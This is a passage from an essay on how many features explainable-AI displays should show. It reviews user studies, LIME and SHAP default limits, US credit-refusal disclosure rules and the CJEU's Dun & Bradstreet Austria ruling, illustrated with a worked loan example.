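The main study had 160 participants, who each saw one type of explanation and judged 30 houses. For each house, they guessed the model's prediction without seeing the weights, guessed again with the explanation, and then saw the answer. This tested whether the explanation helped at the time and whether people had learned anything they could use without it.

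The global explanation helped least. When people could see their explanation, those given the global one were off by $145,100 on average, compared with $66,000 for the other three groups together. When they couldn't see it, the average errors were $270,100 and $172,600 respectively. For the larger houses, people trained on incremental explanations or separate groups were off by about $105,000 less without the explanation than people trained on LIME.

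The incremental explanation's advantage over two separate sets was mainly speed. People trained on global or incremental explanations took an average of 46.8 seconds to guess without seeing the weights, compared with 55.7 seconds for people trained on the other two types. Incremental explanations and separate sets led to similar accuracy, and people did not remember the incremental weights significantly better. Ratings of helpfulness and ease didn't differ between the four types of explanation.

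The participants may have been unusually capable and patient, since another 336 people failed the screening and the median session lasted 96 minutes. More importantly for choosing K, everyone saw the same four features throughout. Participants saw new weights for unusual houses but no additional features, and they could not ask for any.

*Incremental XAI* suggests that a later version could start with very few features and add others for special cases. It also warns that learning a new feature is harder than adjusting what one knows about a familiar one. For example, a loan officer might easily learn that a short credit history matters more for self-employed applicants, but find it harder to consider a feature that appears only in those applicants' files.

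### One chart after another

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) tested what happens when people see more explanations of the same prediction. Thirty data scientists and machine-learning students and researchers judged whether a model's predictions of acute kidney injury were right for 12 patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Six of the predictions were wrong.

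There were three screens for each patient. The first showed one chart of attributions. The second added a curve showing how the prediction would change with the value of the most important feature. The third added Shapley values and a curve for another feature. Participants could revise their answer on each screen.

| Average across the 12 patients | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 65.8% |
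| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

People were close to guessing on the first screen, so a single attribution chart was evidently not enough for this task. But the later improvement may not come entirely from the extra charts, because people also had more time to think about each patient. The researchers had also chosen the 12 patients because three experts, who saw all the explanations, largely agreed about them, and this probably favoured the fullest screen.

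More information didn't always help. For one patient, people were less accurate on the second screen than on the first, and for another, they were less accurate on the third than on the second. Of the 21 people who answered a question about drawbacks, 15 mentioned cognitive load and 7 said the extra explanations could distract from the most important factors.

The participants had experience of machine learning, and an applicant might find four charts much harder. Baniecki and colleagues also used a questionnaire with a fixed sequence instead of letting participants explore an interactive dashboard, so we can't tell from the study which charts people would have opened, or whether they would have stopped before the third screen. The study also didn't test a longer list of attributions, since each new screen added a different kind of explanation.

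### A cut-off that users set

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 people without technical knowledge of AI to help design explanations. In interviews lasting about an hour, participants chose, ranked and combined paper cards that showed different kinds of explanation. The tasks included estimating the price of a house and the risk of diabetes. People generally understood the feature attributions at once, and selected them 143 of the 248 times they could.

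A few participants suggested letting users set a cut-off and hiding any attribution below it. One said this would reduce cognitive load. Another option was to show only the ranking of the features, with the scores available on request.

For the loan applicant, a cut-off of 0.10 leaves three features and a cut-off of 0.05 leaves six. An auditor could set the cut-off to zero to see every feature, including employment length. Unlike a fixed K, a cut-off lets the list grow when many features matter. But if another applicant's prediction depended on twenty features worth 0.03 each, a cut-off of 0.05 would leave the chart empty. Users also need some idea of the scale to choose a sensible cut-off, so the designer still has to provide a default.

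Nobody in the study used a working cut-off, and a suggestion from a few people is weak evidence that most would use one. One participant who proposed clicking on a feature to see its curve added, "I don't think everyone is going to click it".

### When control adds work

Giving users control can help them understand a model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment with 199 people in which interactive explanations of a university admissions model led to better understanding than static ones. But people who can change the inputs may also see more information. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave everyone the same opportunity to generate new explanations, to separate the effects of control and information.

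The experiment, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, had 64 participants, all students of technical subjects. They spent 30 minutes working out how a model classified data with five input features, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the result. Each click produced ten counterfactuals.

One group had fixed settings. Another got random settings at each click. The third group could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

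| Average score | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

People with sliders found the task more demanding than people with fixed settings did, and more frustrating than either of the other groups did. They scored no better on questions about the model. They also felt they understood it less than the fixed-settings group did, although the two groups' scores were similar.

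The experiment varied control over how the software generated explanations, not K. A "show more" button is far simpler than five sliders, so it should add much less work. Still, people with sliders excluded features about a third of the time, compared with 14% under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to simplify the task. If so, users may want controls for hiding features as much as for adding them. The groups were small and the model was easy, so a benefit might still appear with a more complicated model.

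Having to click a button to see the explanation changed people's ratings in an experiment by Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues. Their paper, *Why should I trust you?* (2024), shares its main title with the paper that introduced LIME. They showed 235 people a car insurance recommendation on a fictitious website. The explanation was either 53 or 398 words long, and appeared either automatically or after a click on "Read the explanation". The table gives people's average ratings of how well they understood the system.

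| Display | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| On demand | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer explanation raised perceived understanding when it appeared automatically, but not when people had to ask for it. Nizette and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that having more control gives people the extra work of navigating the information. Another possible reason is that some people never clicked the button and so rated an explanation they hadn't read.

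Both explanations listed the same four main factors, such as driving behaviour and phone use at the wheel, and the longer one added how the system calculated and assessed the risk. The experiment therefore varied the detail about each factor, not the number of factors. It also put the whole explanation behind the button, whereas progressive disclosure would show everyone a short version. The ratings also don't show that people learned less when the explanation was given on demand.

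### What the first screen has to do

Even when users can ask for more features, the designer must choose which to show first. Ordering features by the size of their attributions would show the loan officer three reasons for refusal but not the applicant's good income. Starting with the largest positive and largest negative attributions would show debt ratio, missed payments and income. A higher-level explanation may be a better start than a list of features. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites work by Nourani and colleagues suggesting that people form a more accurate idea of a system if they see such an explanation before detailed local ones.

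The first features should also stay the same when the user asks for more. This is easy with SHAP if the software has already calculated all eight attributions, since the button only reveals the remaining bars. With LIME, going from three features to eight could trigger a new calculation with different random copies and new weights. The library's default option would also switch from forward selection to highest weights. Debt ratio might then get a smaller bar, or missed payments might drop to fourth place, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The designer can avoid this by running LIME once with the largest K the user can choose and hiding the lower-ranked features.

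We also don't know how many people would open the rest. If one applicant in five pressed the button, the other four would judge the decision from the first screen alone. Those who most need the extra features may see no reason to look for them, because a list of three plausible reasons can seem complete. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to free exploration, which is that it doesn't guarantee users will learn what they need. The paper adds that the order in which people see explanations can affect how they interpret them.

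Readers may assume that hidden features had no effect. A button labeled "Five more features, including income and savings, which lowered your risk" corrects that assumption even for someone who never clicks, while "Show more" doesn't indicate whether the hidden features matter.

A vague label may take more effort to read than a full one. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles labelled as partly the work of AI. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, but detailed labels didn't, possibly because the short ones left readers wondering what the AI had done. Readers' ratings of effort on the NASA-TLX questionnaire didn't differ. In interviews, participants said they would ideally get the detail on demand. The labels described the use of AI, not the features behind a prediction, but an explanation that lists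 "three main reasons" could also leave readers wondering about the reasons left out.

A lender could, for example, show applicants three features and auditors all eight by default, with buttons to show more or fewer. This would suit each group better than one fixed number, but the designer would have to choose K for each group.

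## The numbers used in software and in credit law

A designer who doesn't want to choose K can keep the explanation software's default, which is usually ten features. A US lender can follow official guidance, which suggests that giving a refused applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Neither number has a published justification.

### Ten features by default

By default, the Python library lime includes up to ten features when it explains a prediction from tabular data or text, so an explanation could include all eight of the loan applicant's features. With the limit set to ten, the library selects features with its highest-weights routine.

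For images, the library's display function highlights five patches. It leaves out any patch that counts against the class being explained, unless the developer changes another setting. A loan chart with a similar setting would never show the applicant's income or savings, however high K was.

SHAP's waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts from the average prediction, and each bar moves the total up or down until it reaches the prediction being explained. According to SHAP's documentation, the plot shows at most ten bars by default, and if the model has more features than that, the bottom bar combines those with the smallest effects. The example on the *waterfall plot* page uses a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Nine features have their own bars, and the other three share the tenth.

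A limit of ten allows ten named features in lime but only nine in a SHAP waterfall plot if the model has more than ten features. A researcher who compared the two methods at their default settings would therefore show one more named feature for LIME than for SHAP.

SHAP's beeswarm plot, which summarises many predictions, also shows ten features by default, or seven for interactions. If KernelSHAP keeps only ten of a model's 92 features, the waterfall plot shows nine of them individually and groups the tenth with the 82 that have no attribution.

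### What the combined bar hides

The combined bar is the sum of the attributions that don't have their own bars, so the chart still adds up to the prediction. If the loan chart has six rows, the five largest attributions get their own bars and add 0.48 to the average of 0.30. The combined bar adds −0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 = +0.02, which brings the total to 0.80. The next table shows what happens with other limits.

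| Rows in the chart | Features named | Total of named features | Combined bar | Attributions inside it, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.42 | +0.08 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 5 | +0.48 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 6 | +0.43 | +0.07 | 0.07 |

The total is always +0.50, but the length of the combined bar does not reliably show how large the attributions inside it are. In the six-row chart, the combined bar is shorter than the bar any of its three features would have had alone. Its length equals the sum of the sizes of its attributions only in the seven-row chart, because account age and employment length both raised the risk.

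A combined bar can also be the longest on the chart. If the lender's model had another 90 features that each added 0.003, together they would add 0.27, more than debt ratio does. The loan officer couldn't tell which features were responsible, but would see that the named ones were only part of the explanation. LIME's charts have no combined bar because the surrogate uses only the K features shown.

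Researchers sometimes choose to show fewer features. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Designing Local Model-agnostic Explanation Representations* describes a loan application interface whose LIME and SHAP displays gave details of only the six most influential attributes. For the loan applicant, six would be enough to include both income and savings.

The researchers refined the displays with users and then tested them in a laboratory, using eye tracking, self-reports and interviews. Users did not necessarily prefer simple explanations, and their preferences depended partly on their experience with AI. The study compared types of explanation, so it doesn't show whether six attributes work better than four or ten.

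### Four reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the main reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. As of August 2026, *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, stated that the regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

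The commentary cites no research for the number four. Four is also Cowan's estimate of working memory capacity, but the commentary doesn't mention memory, and an applicant can reread the letter instead of holding every reason in mind.

A lender must disclose every principal reason for a refusal, even if there are five, because the figure of four is only advice. The commentary doesn't specify how much a factor must contribute to count as principal, so the lender still has to decide how many reasons to list.

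Sometimes the model should supply fewer than four of the reasons. If a score is borderline and a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's assessment. The commentary's advice applies to the combined total, so if the officer has two reasons, only two should come from the model. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

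The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But it must name the factors the lender actually used, even if their relevance is unclear, as with the age of a car.

### Whether income belongs on the list

The loan applicant's four largest attributions, ignoring signs, are for debt ratio, missed payments, short credit history and income. But income lowered the estimated risk, so it isn't a reason for refusal. The fourth reason would be recent applications, with an attribution of +0.06.

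A lender who copied the four largest bars from a chart into a letter would therefore make a mistake. The letter can list factors without their direction, so the applicant might conclude that the lender thought their income was too low.

Regulation B allows several ways to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. If the loan model adds up separate effects, ranking the positive SHAP attributions gives the same result, because each attribution is

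φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over all applicants

where fᵢ(xᵢ) is the effect of the applicant's value for feature i on the estimated risk. A high value here means more risk, so it corresponds to a low credit score.

Another permitted method compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimate of 0.55 or more, and the estimates for those who barely passed average 0.54. The differences must then add up to 0.80 − 0.54 = 0.26. The figures in the last column are invented.

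| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.22 | +0.08 |
| Missed payments | +0.18 | +0.16 |
| Short credit history | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Income | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Recent applications | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Savings | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Account age | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Employment length | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Sum | +0.50 | +0.26 |

Income isn't a reason by either method. The fourth reason changes from recent applications to account age, because in this example many of the applicants who barely passed had also applied for credit recently. Missed payments also move ahead of debt ratio. The lender could send either list and comply with the regulation.

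The lender might also be able to stop at three reasons, since the commentary does not require a fourth. Debt ratio, missed payments and short credit history make up 79% of the attributions that raised the risk, and adding recent applications would bring this to 89%. The first three also formed a sufficient set in the earlier example, so improving the other features could not have changed the decision. The lender could therefore argue that recent applications were not a principal reason.

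### Four key factors, or five

The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, sets a separate limit for credit scores. When someone asks for their score, the credit reporting agency must list the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance, and the total "shall not exceed 4". If seven factors lowered the score, the person would normally learn about only four.

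The exception to the four-factor limit is the number of inquiries. An inquiry is a request for the person's credit report, such as a lender makes when the person applies for a loan. If inquiries were a key factor, the agency must list them even if four other factors lowered the score more, which brings the total to five. The statute doesn't give a reason for the limit or the exception.

Income would not normally be one of these factors. The notice that the Act prescribes for home-loan applicants describes credit scores as based on credit history and payment patterns.

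A lender who refuses credit because of a credit report must also disclose the score it used, under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) added these score disclosures to Regulation B's model letters. But the CFPB commentary states that listing the key factors behind the score doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, because those factors explain the score and not the lender's decision.

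One refused applicant could therefore receive four reasons for the decision and five key factors for the score, nine items in all. Some, such as missed payments, might appear on both lists. If more than four reasons are too many for most applicants, keeping each list short doesn't solve the problem.

### An EU judgment without a number

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had led to the refusal.

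An expert for the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The CJEU held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

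The judgment does not specify how many factors an explanation must include. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. People must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

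By that standard, income probably belongs in the loan applicant's explanation. Suppose the lender had recorded an annual income of €40,000 when the applicant earned €60,000. Income would still have lowered the estimated risk, so it would not appear in a list of four reasons for refusal, and the applicant would have no cause to check the figure. Correcting the error would not have reversed this refusal, because the three main reasons were enough to guarantee it, but a similar error could decide the outcome for someone closer to the cut-off.

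The court asks for all relevant information in a concise form, which is easier to provide with eight features than with 400. A lender with 400 would have to decide which were relevant or combine some into groups. The judgment rules out both an unexplained formula and an account of every step, but allows a wide range of lengths between them.

### Why common practice is weak evidence

Ten is a widespread default in software, but not every package arrived at it independently. Two R packages use it, according to shapviz's *SHAP Waterfall Plot* and DALEX's *Plot Generic for Break Down Objects*. The developers of another package, shapiq, adapted its waterfall function from SHAP, according to a note in the source code. The function still has the limit of ten, so SHAP and shapiq reflect a single decision.

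Developers who use these packages may also keep the default of ten without considering whether it suits their readers. Similarly, if a survey found that most refusal letters list no more than four reasons, this could simply mean that lenders follow the commentary. It would reveal little about whether applicants understood the letters.

Practice can also influence the research that might otherwise test it. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically compared the top five to ten features, perhaps partly because their software displayed about that many. Researchers who choose K = 10 to match this practice may be relying on the software's default without realising it.

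Common practice would be better evidence if designers had tried several numbers and abandoned the ones that confused people. That requires feedback, which lenders may not get. An applicant who misunderstands a refusal letter might apply to another bank, and the first lender would never learn of the misunderstanding.
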